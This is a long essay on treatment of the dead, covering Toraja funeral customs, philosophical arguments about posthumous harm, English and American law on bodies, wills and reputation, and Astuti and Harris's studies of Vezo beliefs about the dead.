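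Relatives can also make a funeral larger than the children intended. Ne' Sanda, a village elder, explained to Waterson how this happens. Suppose a man dies leaving five children and three siblings. His children meet immediately after his death and decide to give one buffalo each. His siblings want to give one each out of love and respect, which makes eight. The village elders may suggest two more, in the name of his father's family and his mother's. With ten buffalo, the funeral has passed the nine-buffalo mark and must be held in two stages with a long wait between them. The children can try to hold the total at five by letting the other relatives supply some of those animals. But by the old rules they could not refuse their relatives' gifts altogether, and siblings who give a buffalo expect one back at their own funerals.

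Gifts from in-laws create stricter debts. Someone who receives a pig must give back one of about equal size at a later funeral, and children inherit their parents' outstanding debts. Families short of animals often borrow them and pledge their rice land as security. One family pledged a field for two buffaloes in 1978. When the woman who held it died, her children pledged it again to get a spotted buffalo for her funeral. The original owners had to give fourteen buffaloes to recover it. They did so because the field bore an ancestor's name and they would have been ashamed to lose it.

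The relatives must also agree on a funeral date and come home, often from other islands. Pong Masak was still waiting for his funeral after eleven years because his family had not agreed on a date. Lucas Ruruk was a farmer of middle rank, and his family expected 5,000 guests at his funeral, which Michigan Public calls average.

Inheritance can be another motive, as it was for Fustel's Greek and Roman heirs. Around Rantepao and Ma'kale, the two main towns, the heir who kills more buffaloes inherits more of the rice land. People in Malimbong reject this way of dividing land and like to say they don't force each other.

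### What families mean by "sick"

Families may really believe the person has not died. When Pairuan brought his father lunch, a man named Henry told Sieber that the soul of a dead person lives on and needs to eat. "For us, Pong Masak is not dead yet," he said.

Henry does not seem to have meant that Pong Masak might recover, since the family would then be expected to look for a cure. When a Toraja person is ill, a diviner may work out which prohibition the patient has broken, or the patient may promise the ancestors an offering if he gets well. Some people have even changed religion in the hope of recovering. A *to makula'* instead receives formalin injections, which nobody would give a living patient, and his children have already met to plan his funeral.

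The embalming and the buffaloes show that families know the body will not recover. Failing to look for a cure would be weaker evidence. Emory ScholarBlogs' *Funeral Traditions in Tana Toraja* (2018), which summarises a talk by the anthropologist Kelli Swazey, notes that the Toraja make little effort to prolong life in old age or terminal illness. A death certificate would also be weaker evidence, since a family can fill in a government form without accepting the government's view of when someone dies.

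Henry may have meant something else. In the older Toraja view, a person's breath leaves through the top of the head at death, but the *bombo* does not set out for Puya until the body has gone to the tomb. Someone who says that Indo Lai is not dead may mean that she is still in the house and has not begun her journey, which is consistent with embalming her. Pérez Arribas, in *Torajan Funeral Rites and Cultural Definitions of Death*, reports that people believe the dead can sense their surroundings. Tsintjilonis (2007), in *The Death-Bearing Senses in Tana Toraja*, describes the connection between the living and the dead as a relationship of the senses. People who think this way really do intend the rice for her.

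A guide named Agustinus Galugu gave visitors a quite different account of the custom from Henry's. Before the Vice reporter met Indo Lai, he told her not to be afraid. "The soul rises," he said. "The body is just clothing."

This is easier to understand if calling the dead "sick" is part of a rule about how to speak and behave, which people can follow whatever they believe about the soul. Families lay the body down like a sleeper, pretend not to notice the smell, and change their words and the body's position at the right point in the funeral. Like the Tallensi elders, they can do this without knowing where the dead are.

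The rule may also solve a practical problem. The Toraja divide their rituals into those of the east, for life and fertility, and those of the west, for the dead, and say the two must stay on "separate paths". Coville found that people made a concerted effort to keep anything connected with death away from the rest of life, which is difficult with a corpse in the house. If the family says the dead woman is ill and lays her down as a living person would lie, perhaps it can cook and sleep beside her without mixing death with the rest of life. This is an inference, but it would explain why the usual words for her are "sick" and "asleep", which also apply to the living.

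People can follow a rule and still be sincere, as when they say good morning out of politeness and also mean it. Pairuan may have spoken to his father out of habit or affection, or because he thought his father could hear him.

The most popular explanation outside Toraja is about grief. In *Why Do People of Toraja Live with Their Dead Relatives for Months* (2026), Seasia says that a slow death gives families time to adjust, which may well be true. In one funeral song, a dead woman tells the living to let go of her as they would let go of the plough after a hard day in the fields. A person Maćkowiak interviewed for *Christian and Indigenous* (2024) said that one purpose of the ritual was to comfort the family and reduce its sadness.

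The length of the wait, however, depends largely on rank and money, not grief. A commoner whose mother goes to the tomb after one night presumably misses her as much as a nobleman misses his. The crying also does not simply fade over the years. In Nooy-Palm and Schefold's account, the wailing starts when the relatives turn the body. Indo Lai's relatives wailed on the last day of her funeral as if she had just died, although she had been dead for three years.

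The anthropologist Jane Wellenkamp, who recorded Toraja life histories with Douglas Hollan, found that people generally try to stay calm because they think intense sorrow is dangerous. At a funeral, they may sob and call out to the dead for a limited time, with others' approval. The custom therefore seems to concentrate much of the grief in one public event. Toraja children learn this early. In 2007 Waterson asked 451 schoolchildren to write about a ceremony they had attended, and 401 chose a funeral. As she reports in Fox's collection *Expressions of Austronesian Thought and Emotions* (2018), many wrote that people have a duty to share the feelings of others. A substantial number also worried about funeral debts, since the money for buffaloes might otherwise pay for their schooling.

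The evidence best fits the view that treating the dead as sick is a rule of conduct. Some people who follow it also believe that the dead person is present and hungry, and some probably find the delay before the funeral a comfort, but the practice does not require either.

### In the household but not yet an ancestor

A *to makula'* has a recognised place in the family. Her relatives owe her food and company, and above all a funeral. She cannot yet give blessings as an ancestor does, because those come only after she has reached Puya and her bones are in the tomb. The Dayak mourners Hertz described feared the souls of the waiting dead. Toraja who talked to Waterson about the pressure to hold a proper funeral spoke more of *longko'*, a family's sense of honour and shame, than of fear. They connected *longko'* above all with the family's ancestral house and its treatment of the dead.

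Indo' Rembon, a friend of Waterson's, once said that if she knew she was dying, she would go to her daughter in Makassar, the provincial capital. If she died there, her children would not be shamed into an expensive funeral and might not have to pledge the family rice fields. She evidently expected relatives and neighbours to hold her children to the funeral even if she told them not to bother, which suggests that they did not owe it only to her. Fifteen years later she had given up the idea of moving, because Makassar was too hot and food tasted better in the mountains.

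In the older view, a stingy funeral also harmed the dead person, who would be poor in Puya without enough buffaloes. Few Toraja now officially hold that view. Budiman (2013), in *Contemporary Funeral Rituals of Sa'dan Toraja*, estimates that almost 90 per cent of them gave up the ancestral religion in less than a century, mostly for Christianity. About 35,000 people still followed it at the 1990 census. The government classes it as a form of Hinduism, and Maćkowiak found only 4,049 Hindus in recent official figures for the area. One Christian told Waterson that when converts worried about their ancestors, he answered that it was natural to dream of the dead, but that the dead were no longer present and could not send blessings.

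Yet funerals have grown larger. Waterson quotes the anthropologist Toby Volkman, who saw "a simultaneous blossoming of both ritual activity and doubt" in 1985. People can hardly be killing buffaloes now mainly because they believe the dead need them, since most people belong to a church and the churches reject that belief. Christians tend to speak instead of respect and love for the dead, and their debts and reputations still depend on the animals. But the older idea has not entirely gone. One person told Maćkowiak that parents come second only to God, and that children cannot become poor by giving to them, because they have their parents' blessing.

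Toraja churches have argued over some of the same questions as Rome did in China. Traditionally, families placed the wooden effigy, or *tau-tau*, where it could watch the buffalo fights, because they believed the dead person's spirit was in or near it. The main Protestant church called this idolatry, and in 1983 it expelled three leading pastors who had attended a funeral with a newly carved effigy. Ten years later, when carvers often worked from photographs, at least some Christians had agreed that a *tau-tau* was only a likeness, no different from a photograph.

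Other churches reject the sacrifices. American missionaries told the anthropologist Kathleen Adams, whom Maćkowiak cites, that members of their church, KIBAID, could not slaughter buffaloes at funerals. Pentecostals also forbid members to take part. They have won most of their converts in the south, where rank is strictest, by offering the people who can least afford the sacrifices a way to avoid the expense. Most families do not take this option. A visitor quoted in Briefly's *The hidden power of grief rituals* found in 2024 that people still expected a funeral to match the dead person's standing, even if the family had to sell land or borrow.

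Waterson found that most people wanted a large funeral so that the living would remember them. A son who joins a Pentecostal church and buries his mother without sacrificing a buffalo may keep the rice fields, but he may deny her something she had hoped for all her life.

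## Posthumous interests in Western philosophy and law

A Toraja mother who hoped all her life for a large funeral will never learn that her son gave her a small one. If death has ended her completely, it is hard to see how the small funeral could be bad for her. In *Posthumous Harm*, Heathwood (2026) raises the same problem with a simpler case, in which a man named Zed asks his family to cremate him and they bury him instead.

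Philosophers who discuss Zed usually assume that there is no afterlife, since if he could watch his own burial, he might simply be upset by it. Whether they think the burial is bad for him depends partly on what they think makes a life go well. Hedonists hold that only pleasure and pain are good or bad for people in themselves, so a burial Zed cannot feel is not bad for him. Desire theorists hold that a life goes worse when the person does not get what he wants, and Zed wanted cremation. Other philosophers list several things that are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. If false belief is on the list, and Zed died believing his family would cremate him, the burial is bad for him because it makes that belief false.

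### Harm that nobody feels

Aristotle reported in the fourth century BCE that people think a dead man can have good and bad fortune, as a living man can without knowing it. He mentioned honours, dishonours and how the man's children fare. Heathwood turns this thought into an argument with two premises:

1. An event can be bad for someone even if it makes no difference to his experience.
2. If that is possible, an event after someone's death can also be bad for him.
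3. So an event after someone's death can be bad for him.

People who reject the first premise think that what someone never experiences, even indirectly, cannot hurt him. In a 1970 essay on death, Thomas Nagel gave the counterexample of a man whose friends betray him, mock him behind his back and despise him while being polite to his face, without his ever finding out. Most people think this man's life is going worse than he supposes. Nagel argued that discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because betrayal is bad, and not the other way round.

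Dees (2019) adapts Robert Nozick's experience machine thought experiment in *Primum Non Nocere Mortuis*. Robin secretly connects Reginald to a machine that gives him the experience of a happy marriage, two accomplished children and a Nobel Prize, and Reginald dies without leaving it. If experience is all that matters, Robin has not harmed him.

Joel Feinberg, the American philosopher whose papers in the 1970s opened the modern debate, thought the second premise followed easily. He reasoned that if a lie can harm a man who never learns of it, his death should make no difference. Ernest Partridge replied in 1981 that the two cases are indeed alike, but that neither the unaware man nor the dead one is harmed. He suspected that people who see harm in such cases are tacitly allowing for the chance that the victim will find out. This is a fair worry about the examples, but his conclusion is hard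 to accept. It implies that a wife who despised her husband for forty years did him no harm if she hid it perfectly.

Even so, Feinberg drew his conclusion too quickly, because Nagel's betrayed man exists when his friends laugh at him, but Zed no longer exists when his family lowers the coffin.

### A desire that fails after death

People who believe in unfelt harm usually say that it consists of a frustrated desire. Asker (2024), in *Posthumous Harm and Changing Desires*, states the general principle that an event harms someone if she wants a proposition to be true and the event makes it false. Zed wants his family to cremate him, and the burial frustrates that desire. His feelings are irrelevant, because on this view a desire is fulfilled when the world turns out as the person wanted, even if he never enjoys the result.

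The principle describes one way something can be bad for a person and allows for others, so its defenders can agree with hedonists that pain is bad too. They can also exclude desires that are not worth having, such as a wish to spend one's life counting blades of grass. Under this principle, Zed's interest in his cremation is a posthumous interest because he has it while alive, but other people can meet or thwart it only after he dies.

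Scarre (2013), in *The vulnerability of the dead*, tests this account on two lives. In the Greek story, King Priam of Troy lived to see the Greeks destroy his city and kill his children. Scarre imagines Priam dying while the Greek fleet was still at sea. He would have died content, but it seems odd to say that all was therefore well with him, since everything he had worked for was about to collapse.

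The second life is that of "Vin Gough", a painter who craves recognition, never gets it and dies in a garret convinced that he has failed. Later, galleries pay millions for his pictures. His ambition has succeeded, yet it sounds strained to say that he was doing well all along. Scarre explains the difference by saying that well-being has several parts, and that Priam's story draws attention to his projects while the painter's draws attention to his misery. A more confident painter, who did not mind neglect because he was working for posterity, would have gained from later fame.

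That seems right, and Zed resembles the confident painter. He did not ask for the pleasure of being cremated, only for the cremation.

A few philosophers explain posthumous harm without appealing to the dead person's desires. Kant wrote that someone who falsely repeats something evil about him in a hundred years "injures me right now". Barbara Baum Levenbook argues that sexual abuse degrades a woman in a coma, whatever she feels, and that abuse of a corpse likewise degrades the person whose body it was. Her account explains the horror of desecration better than the desire account does, since few people ever form a wish about being desecrated. But it does not explain how an ordinary burial could wrong Zed, because such a burial degrades nobody and is the wrong treatment for him only because of his own preference.

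### The missing subject

Epicurus, who taught in Athens around 300 BCE, argued that death is nothing to us, because while we exist it has not come, and once it has come we do not exist. The philosopher Steven Luper sets out a version that covers later events as well, in his encyclopedia article *Death* (2019). Applied to Zed, it runs as follows:

1. An event can affect someone only by causing something to happen in him.
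2. Nothing can cause anything to happen in a person while he does not exist.
3. Zed does not exist after his death.
4. So the burial cannot affect Zed after his death.
5. No event can cause anything to happen before the event itself.
6. So the burial cannot affect Zed while he is alive.
7. So the burial never affects Zed, and an event that never affects someone cannot harm him.

Partridge wrote, "Nothing happens to the dead", and Joan Callahan reached a similar conclusion in 1987. Both thought that harm needs a victim and that no victim exists after death.

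If a harm needs a victim, the victim must exist when the harm occurs, but need not exist when the act that leads to it occurs. If a company dumps toxic waste near a house two years before Jules is born there, the waste can plainly harm him later, for instance by making him ill. Heathwood distinguishes four accounts of where the harm to Zed might be.

### Harm to the living man

Zed wanted to be cremated, and George Pitcher in 1984, and Feinberg in a book of the same year, held that burying him harms him as he was before he died. On their view, it was bad for him to have a desire that was going to fail, though nobody could have known that it would. In Feinberg's version, the harm begins when the person acquires the interest. If Zed decided on cremation at forty and died at eighty, he spent forty years with a desire that was going to fail.

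Heathwood explains why the burial does not reach back in time and change Zed. Suppose Mia smokes a cigarette today and announces that it is her last, and in five years she smokes another. The later cigarette changes nothing that happened today and only settles whether what she said was true. Zed's desire also concerns the future, so a later event settles whether it is a frustrated desire. The burial does not alter his brain, mood or sleep at sixty. Pitcher and Feinberg can therefore accept that causes never come after their effects. They reject step 1 of Luper's argument, the claim that an event can affect someone only by causing something in him.

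Several critics think this is too easy. Walter Glannon objects that harm is a change for the worse in someone's body or mind, and the living Zed undergoes no such change. Dees compares the posthumous change in status to the one in 2016, when Shakespeare became a man who had been dead for four hundred years. That change was real, but it did not hurt him. James Stacey Taylor accepts that later events can determine what was true earlier, but he wants an argument that they can determine whether someone was harmed.

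Heathwood replies that the second step is as ordinary as the first. If having a frustrated desire is bad for someone, and the burial makes Zed's desire a frustrated one, then having it was bad for him, and nothing about time is left to explain. Glannon and Dees's actual objection is to the premise that a frustrated desire can be bad for someone who feels nothing, and it would apply equally to a living man.

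Callahan objects that if the harm occurs during Zed's life, a careless undertaker would seem to be guilty decades before doing anything. Raymond Belliotti answers that people can deserve blame only once they have acted, even if the harm occurs earlier.

The harder problem is when the harm occurs. People do not normally think they have got what they wanted until it happens, so it is strange to date the harm to the years when Zed was making his plans. But dating harm to the event that frustrates a desire has odd results too. Suppose Fabienne has just become a fan of the Los Angeles Dodgers and wishes they had won the 2018 World Series. Their defeat was hardly bad for her in 2018, when she did not care about baseball.

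### Harm after death, or at no time

Other philosophers date the harm to the burial, which is more natural, and look for something that still exists then and can suffer it. In the 1970s Feinberg proposed that the interest itself is harmed. He later gave this up because it treated each interest as if it were "a little person in its own right". Daniel Sperling suggests a non-material "Human Subject" that always exists, and Christopher Frugé once argued that people continue as abstract objects. Neither being is conscious, and it is unclear why anything that happened to either would be bad for Zed.

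Dees has a more appealing candidate, Zed's life considered as a whole. Biographers already treat a life as something they can study after the person has died. In 1972 a man damaged Michelangelo's *Pietà* with a hammer, more than four hundred years after the sculptor's death. Dees thinks people can damage a life in the same way, at the time of the insult, so he need not date the harm earlier. But a statue cannot be wronged, so the attack matters for Michelangelo's sake only if damage to his work is bad for him, which was the original question. Belliotti, who also appeals to the biographical life, concedes that the burial cannot harm Zed, although it can make Zed's life less valuable.

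Harriet Baber holds that the burial is bad for Zed when it happens, even though he no longer exists, so she does not need to invent a substitute. Frugé has since come to agree with her. Her view is appealingly simple, but it requires her to reject a principle that most people find obvious, and it is not clear what makes the badness Zed's once he is gone.

The remaining possibility is that the burial harms Zed at no particular time. Nagel wrote that a person has a definite place and time, but the goods and ills that befall him may not have one. This cannot be true of every harm, because a headache is bad for someone exactly while it lasts. Heathwood thinks making an exception only for events after death looks contrived.

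Luper makes the idea more plausible by comparing whole lives. The value of an event for a person is the value of his life with the event minus the value it would have had without it. In symbols,

V(S, E) = IV(S, W<sub>E</sub>) − IV(S, W<sub>~E</sub>),

where S is the person, E the event, W<sub>E</sub> the actual world and W<sub>~E</sub> the nearest world in which E does not happen. IV is the total of what is good and bad in itself for S in that world. Suppose Zed's life would have been worth 100 with the cremation and is worth 95 without it. The burial then has a value of −5 for him, and there is no more need to date that figure than to date the difference between two people's heights.

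The formula shows how a harm could lack a date, but not that there is a harm. A hedonist would enter 100 on both sides and so would find no harm. A value of 95 requires something in Zed's life to be worse. The obvious candidate is his frustrated desire, which leads back to Pitcher and Feinberg's account. Their answer is probably the best of the four for someone who wanted a particular thing, because it keeps a real person as the victim, and the odd dates it gives to harms are easier to accept than a harm without a victim.

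### Strangers and roller coasters

Not every frustrated desire seems to matter to the person who had it. Derek Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with a disease that people believe is fatal. He strongly wants the stranger to recover and never sees him again. Years later, unknown to Parfit, the stranger recovers. If every fulfilled desire improves a life, the recovery makes Parfit's life better, which is hard to believe.

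Parfit suggested counting only desires about one's own life. Another suggestion is to count only aims, meaning things the person has done something to bring about. Zed's desire passes both tests, since what happens to his body is presumably about him and he told his family what he wanted. The tests give different results for a woman who spends her life trying to save Venice. Douglas Portmore and Christopher Belshaw deny that the city's survival after her death is good for her, because it does not concern her own life or interests. The test of aims seems to describe her better, because saving the city was certainly her aim, and if the sea destroys Venice a year after she dies, much of what she did was for nothing.

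Mark Overvold proposed a narrower theory. He counted only desires for events that cannot happen unless the person exists at the time, which excludes every posthumous interest. His theory is tidy, but people who already think the burial is bad for Zed have no reason to adopt it.

Richard Brandt's example is more troublesome. His six-year-old son has decided to celebrate his fiftieth birthday with a roller-coaster ride. If the son no longer wants the ride at fifty, nobody has any reason to put him on it. The simplest explanation, that a desire stops counting when the person stops having it, would also discount Zed's desire to be cremated, because by the time of his funeral he no longer wants anything.

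One reply is that many desires carry an unspoken condition. Most people who want to go for a walk tomorrow want to go only if they still feel like it then. People who ask to be cremated don't make the request conditional on still wanting it when they are dead. This difference distinguishes Zed from an ordinary child, but not from one who insists that he must have his ride even if he no longer wants it by then.

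David Boonin accepts that missing the ride is bad for the determined child. He argues that the rest of the man's life goes better without the ride, but that his life as a whole then contains one more unfulfilled desire. Asker thinks this does not answer the real objection, that a man who has changed his mind loses nothing at all. She would count a desire only if the person still has it when the time comes, or has lost it without changing his mind. The boy's desire therefore doesn't count, because he changed his mind, but Zed's does, because he lost it only by dying. If Zed had decided in his last week that he preferred burial, his earlier wish would no longer count.

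Heathwood thinks this view gives past desires too much weight. Suppose the boy lost his wish to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday because he hit his head, not because he changed his mind. His family still seems free to ignore the wish. But the example may be persuasive partly because the wish is childish. If a lifelong Buddhist lost her vegetarian convictions through a head injury, many of her friends would hesitate to serve her meat. Serious commitments seem to keep more of their moral weight after an accident than childish ones do, and wishes about one's own funeral are often serious.

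Finally, one could reply that missing the ride harms the son, but that the harm is in the past and no longer matters. Parfit describes a patient who either had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or will have one hour tomorrow, and who will remember neither. Most people in his position would hope they had the ten hours yesterday. But Zed's harm is also in the past, so his family could ignore it for the same reason. They may not be entitled to, though, because people discount their own past pain more readily than a friend's, and Zed's family are deciding about someone else.

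### Wronging the dead without harming them

People who doubt that the dead can be harmed often still think that Zed's family treats him badly. Living people can be wronged without being harmed. A neighbour who lets himself into a house, reads the owner's diary and leaves everything as he found it may do no harm, but he has wronged the owner.

The burial could be a wrong of this kind if Zed had a right to decide what happened to his body, or if his daughter had promised him a cremation. Only Zed could have released her from that promise, and he can't do so now that he is dead.

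This does not entirely avoid Epicurus's objection. If someone must exist for an event to harm him, perhaps he must also exist for others to violate his rights. Pitcher's answer works here as well. The daughter made her promise to a living man, and by breaking it she makes it true that he relied on a promise she would not keep. *Speaking of the Dead*, another paper by Scarre, gives the same account of slander, in which the victim is the person who once lived.

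Partridge denied that the dead have interests but thought it wrong to ignore their wills or defame them. Living people care about what happens after they die, and they can plan for it only if others generally keep their word. Alfred Nobel would hardly have endowed his prizes if he had expected his heirs to take the money. People who disregard the wishes of the dead weaken an arrangement they will want to rely on themselves.

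Dees objects that this cannot explain every case. In one example, Tyrone, aged 27, dies in a car crash. He had never shown much interest in having children, but his mother wants a grandchild and orders doctors to retrieve his sperm. Hardly anyone has expectations about retrieving sperm from the dead, so there is no established practice for her to weaken, yet many people would think she was wronging her son. Dees also argues that if the dead have no interests, people should give up the illusion of projecting themselves into the future. That goes too far, because Nobel could care about science after his death without imagining that he would benefit from it.

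The historian Antoon De Baets tries to keep duties to the dead without giving the dead rights. *The posthumous dignity of dead persons* (De Baets, 2023) describes the dead as "past persons" whose dignity obliges the living to respect and protect them. De Baets has drafted a declaration of these duties, which include following a dead person's reasonable wishes about their body. His main evidence is that people almost everywhere treat their dead with respect and find mistreatment outrageous. But people might do this for the sake of the bereaved. De Baets himself says that the dead do not really benefit from the duties and that society benefits most. If so, the living have the strongest complaint when someone neglects the duties.

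### Bodies and organs in law

An English court heard a case similar to Zed's in 1882. Henry Crookenden had asked his friend Miss Williams to cremate him, put the ashes in a particular Wedgwood vase and recover the cost from his executors. The executors had him buried. According to the summary of *Williams v Williams*, she then had the body dug up and cremated in Milan, because she could not lawfully have it cremated in Britain, and claimed her expenses. Mr Justice Kay rejected her claim, so she had to pay for the cremation herself. He held that nobody can own a corpse, so people cannot dispose of their own bodies by will, and their instructions about them have no legal force.

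The Spectator remarked at the time that the public probably did not know of the doctrine, and noted that people often left their bodies to the College of Surgeons. In 2006 the High Court repeated that executors normally decide what happens to the body and that the dead person's directions do not bind them. This was still the law in England and Wales in December 2026, though courts may give a person's wishes some weight. The Law Commission's *Rights and obligations relating to funerary methods, funerals and remains* describes a review, begun in March 2026, of whether to make such wishes binding. The commission plans to publish a draft Bill in mid-2028.

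Judges have some room to follow a dead person's wishes. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Funeral and Burial Instructions* discusses a fifteen-year-old boy in England who had asked for cremation before he killed himself. His mother wanted to bury him with her family, while the uncle who had brought him up wanted to follow his wishes. The court gave the body to the uncle. When a will gives no funeral instructions and the executors disagree, a judge may have to choose. Pawlowski (2026), in *Funeral Arrangements and Family Wishes*, discusses a 2025 case in which the High Court ordered a cremation with Hindu rites. American courts go further and put the person's own wishes before everyone else's, according to a consultation paper by the Victorian Law Reform Commission.

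Under England's Human Tissue Act 2004, a person's refusal to donate organs stays in force after death, and relatives cannot consent in his place. Dees describes a man named Antonio who tells his family all his life that he wants to be buried with his body intact. In England, his wife could not donate his kidneys, but his executors could have him cremated despite his wish to be buried.

Criminal law gives the dead only patchy protection. The Law Commission found that no single offence clearly covers the mistreatment or concealment of a body, and in November 2026 it announced another review. *UK Law Commission to study offences against dead bodies, human remains* (Carolino, 2026) reports that the commissioner in charge, Penney Lewis, appealed both to respect for the dead and to concern for their families, which are different reasons that could each support a law.

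### Wills and reputations

A will is a dead person's strongest legal instrument, but its force depends on where they lived. In England, courts can override it to provide for a spouse, child or dependant. The people who inherit can sometimes override it too, if everyone with a stake agrees. In *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), a man had left shares to his great-nephew, to be held in trust until the great-nephew turned twenty-five. The great-nephew asked for them at twenty-one and got them, because nobody else had a stake in them. A Massachusetts court refused a similar request in *Claflin v Claflin* (1889), and American courts generally will not end a trust early when that would defeat an important purpose of the person who set it up, even if all the beneficiaries agree.

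Reputation gets less protection. Under a common-law maxim, a personal claim dies with the person. England abandoned this rule for most claims in 1934 but kept it for defamation. Nobody can sue there for a libel on the dead, and even a claim for a libel published during someone's lifetime ends when he dies. Relatives can sue only if the statement also defames them. Feinberg thought the law was based on the maxim that what a dead man doesn't know can't hurt him. That cannot be the whole reason, because a living person can sue over a libel that he never felt.

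Other countries go further. In 1971 Germany's Constitutional Court upheld a ban on *Mephisto*, Klaus Mann's novel about a character modelled on the actor Gustaf Gründgens, who had died in 1963. The court held that the state's duty to protect human dignity continues after death, but that the need for protection fades as memories of the dead person fade. Mbiti's living-dead similarly lose their place as memories of them fade. Scarre disagrees, arguing in *Speaking of the Dead* that slandering a long-dead person is as wrong as slandering someone who died recently. If the victim is the person who once lived, time does not reduce the wrong, though it does make preventing it more burdensome. De Baets, who wants to protect the dead, warns that broad laws about their memory can censor historians.

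### The rule against perpetuities

The dead could harm the living if they controlled property for ever. Suppose Zed leaves his house in trust for the first of his descendants to become a doctor. That might take three hundred years, and until then nobody would know who would end up owning the house. English judges began to limit such gifts in the seventeenth century through the rule against perpetuities. In its classic form, the rule voided a gift unless it was certain from the start that anyone who became entitled to it would do so no later than twenty-one years after the death of someone alive when the gift took effect.

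That limit was partly like Mbiti's rule, since it tied the dead man's power to the lifetimes of people whose lives had overlapped with his. An Act of 2009 replaced it with a fixed period of 125 years for most new English wills, so Zed's gift would now fail only if no descendant qualified within that period. Charitable trusts can last indefinitely. Some American states, including South Dakota since 1983, have also abolished the limit for private trusts, so a rich family that sets up a trust there can keep following an ancestor's instructions for as long as the money lasts.

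The rule does not depend on any view about whether the dead have interests. The living need the land, which is a reason to support the rule whether one thinks the dead have no interests or many. If the modern English period applied to the grandmother in Mbiti's example, who died in 1950, a trust could hold her field for the family until 2075. Selling the field in 2076 would frustrate her wish as much as selling it in 2074, but no court would stop the later sale.

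## What people say about the dead when psychologists ask them

The Vezo, who live by fishing on the west coast of Madagascar, act as though their dead still want many things. They build tombs for them, tell them the family news and offer them rice. But when Astuti and Harris asked Vezo adults questions such as whether a dead man's heart still beat or whether he could hear, about three-quarters of the answers were no (*Understanding Mortality and the Life of the Ancestors in Rural Madagascar*, 2008).

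Arthur Wolf had also got conflicting answers about ancestors in Taiwan when he asked at different times. The anthropologist Rita Astuti and the psychologist Paul Harris deliberately changed the circumstances by telling people different stories before asking the same questions.

### Work for the dead

Astuti did fieldwork between 1987 and 2004 in Betania, a Vezo village of about a thousand people. In *Working for the dead*, Astuti (1995) describes how families there replace the wooden fence around a tomb with a concrete one and then, often many years later, replace the wooden crosses inside it. People say that the dead want clean, solid houses, and that an ancestor who does not get one appears in dreams and causes minor illnesses. The head of the family may promise that work will begin soon, but if he breaks his promise, the ancestors may kill someone.

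In one case the fence and crosses cost about 700,000 Malagasy francs, two cattle and a case of beer. Guests helped, but the family's own share was about the price of nine canoes. The Vezo describe themselves as bad at managing money, and several relatives who had agreed to pay in instalments said they would rather keep the cash at home until they had the full amount.

Building the fence is also a party. Once the old fence is down, people eat, drink and dance on top of the dead, because they think the dead miss being alive and enjoy the noise. The head of one family that brought a tape recorder explained the machine to the ancestors beforehand so that they would not feel left out. The crosses stand for the dead themselves. When men raised the new cross of a woman who had died in childbirth more than fifteen years earlier, her husband said the children who had never known her could at last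 see their mother.

The living also hope that the dead will leave them in peace. Contented ancestors stay out of people's dreams, and because concrete is durable, a family that has finished the work can expect no complaints from them for a long time. Graeber found much the same wish among the Merina, who exhume their dead, a practice most Vezo consider taboo.

In *What happens after death?*, Astuti (2007) explains the idea behind these demands. A person's spirit leaves the body for good at death and moves about like wind. Living people see it only in dreams, where a dead mother might complain that she is hungry because her son can't be bothered to buy her food.

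The same villagers can be matter-of-fact about a corpse. In 2004 Astuti helped to prepare the body of a 37-year-old woman. The blanket around the body had got wet on a river crossing, and Astuti suggested moving it closer to the fire. One of the women told her not to worry, since the dead woman could no longer feel hot or cold. The next morning they washed her in water that chilled their own hands. They yanked a comb through her hair, and one of them remarked that it could no longer hurt her.

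### Two stories and fourteen questions

Astuti and Harris wanted to know whether people who say such different things in different places would do the same in an interview. For their first study, Astuti interviewed 56 children aged 8 to 17 and 46 adults aged 19 to 71, all from Betania. She told them that people had different opinions about her questions and that she was interested in every opinion.

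Half of each group heard the "corpse" story, in which a hard-working man called Rampy has a bad attack of malaria. His wife and children take him to hospital, where he gets four injections, and three days later he dies. The other half heard the "tomb" story, about a man called Rapeto who dies with many of his grandchildren around him. They now often dream about him. His family has built his cross, and they are happy because the work has gone well.

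Astuti then asked fourteen questions about the dead man. Seven were about his body: whether his eyes worked, his ears worked, his legs moved, his heart beat, his stomach needed food, a cut on his hand would heal, and he was getting older. The other seven were about his mind: whether he could see, hear people talking, feel hungry, feel cold, know his wife's name, remember where his house was, and miss his children.

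| | Corpse story | Tomb story |
|---|---|---|
| Children who said all fourteen functions had stopped | 46% | 4% |
| Adults who said all fourteen functions had stopped | 35% | 17% |
| Average number of functions said to have stopped, out of 14 | 12.1 | 9.9 |

People who heard about Rampy thought that about two of the fourteen functions continued after death, while those who heard the tomb story, about Rapeto, thought that about four did. Even those who heard the tomb story answered no to most of the questions.

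They were much more likely to say that the mind continued than that the body did. Adults said the body still worked in 9 per cent of their answers. The figure was 29 per cent for seeing, hearing and feeling hungry, and 58 per cent for knowing his wife's name, remembering his house and missing his children. Children followed the same order but were more sceptical about the mind, with 20 per cent for the first group of mental functions and 35 per cent for the second. These figures combine the two stories, and Astuti and Harris did not publish results for single questions, so we can't tell how many people thought that Rapeto could hear.

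People who thought that something continued after death disagreed about what. Some thought the dead man could still hear, others that he still knew his wife's name and his house, and a few that all seven mental functions survived.

Astuti's separate account of the adults gives the effect of the story on the mental questions alone. After the corpse story, 43 per cent said that every mental function had stopped, against 13 per cent after the tomb story. (The second figure does not quite fit the 17 per cent in the table, since anyone who says that all fourteen functions have stopped must include the seven mental ones. With 23 adults for each story, the difference is one person.)

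### What the youngest children thought

The second study involved eighteen five-year-olds and sixteen seven-year-olds. Astuti showed each child a picture of a dead man and, a week before or after, a picture of a dead bird of a kind that Vezo children often hunt. She asked fourteen questions about each. She added some questions to which the right answer was yes, to catch children who gave the same answer every time. She left out five younger children who got more than one of these wrong.

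The five-year-olds said that, on average, 14.2 of the 28 functions had stopped, about what they would have scored by guessing. The seven-year-olds said that 22.4 had stopped, and they made no distinction between body and mind. This is evidence against the psychologist Jesse Bering's claim that young children naturally expect minds to survive death and lose that expectation as they learn biology. Vezo children seem to learn first that death ends everything, and later add the idea that something survives. But the seven-year-olds never heard the tomb story, and Astuti and Harris allow that it might have changed their answers. They also suspect that the five-year-olds knew more than they said, because Vezo children of that age are very shy about answering questions.

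Children have plenty of chances to learn the biology of death. Astuti (2011), in *Death, ancestors and the living dead*, describes a three-year-old who ran crying to his grandmother with a bird that was no longer "going". When Astuti asked what he had done to it, he said he had cut its head off. But adults deliberately tell children nothing about ancestors, because they think this knowledge would make a child more vulnerable to a visit from an angry dead relative.

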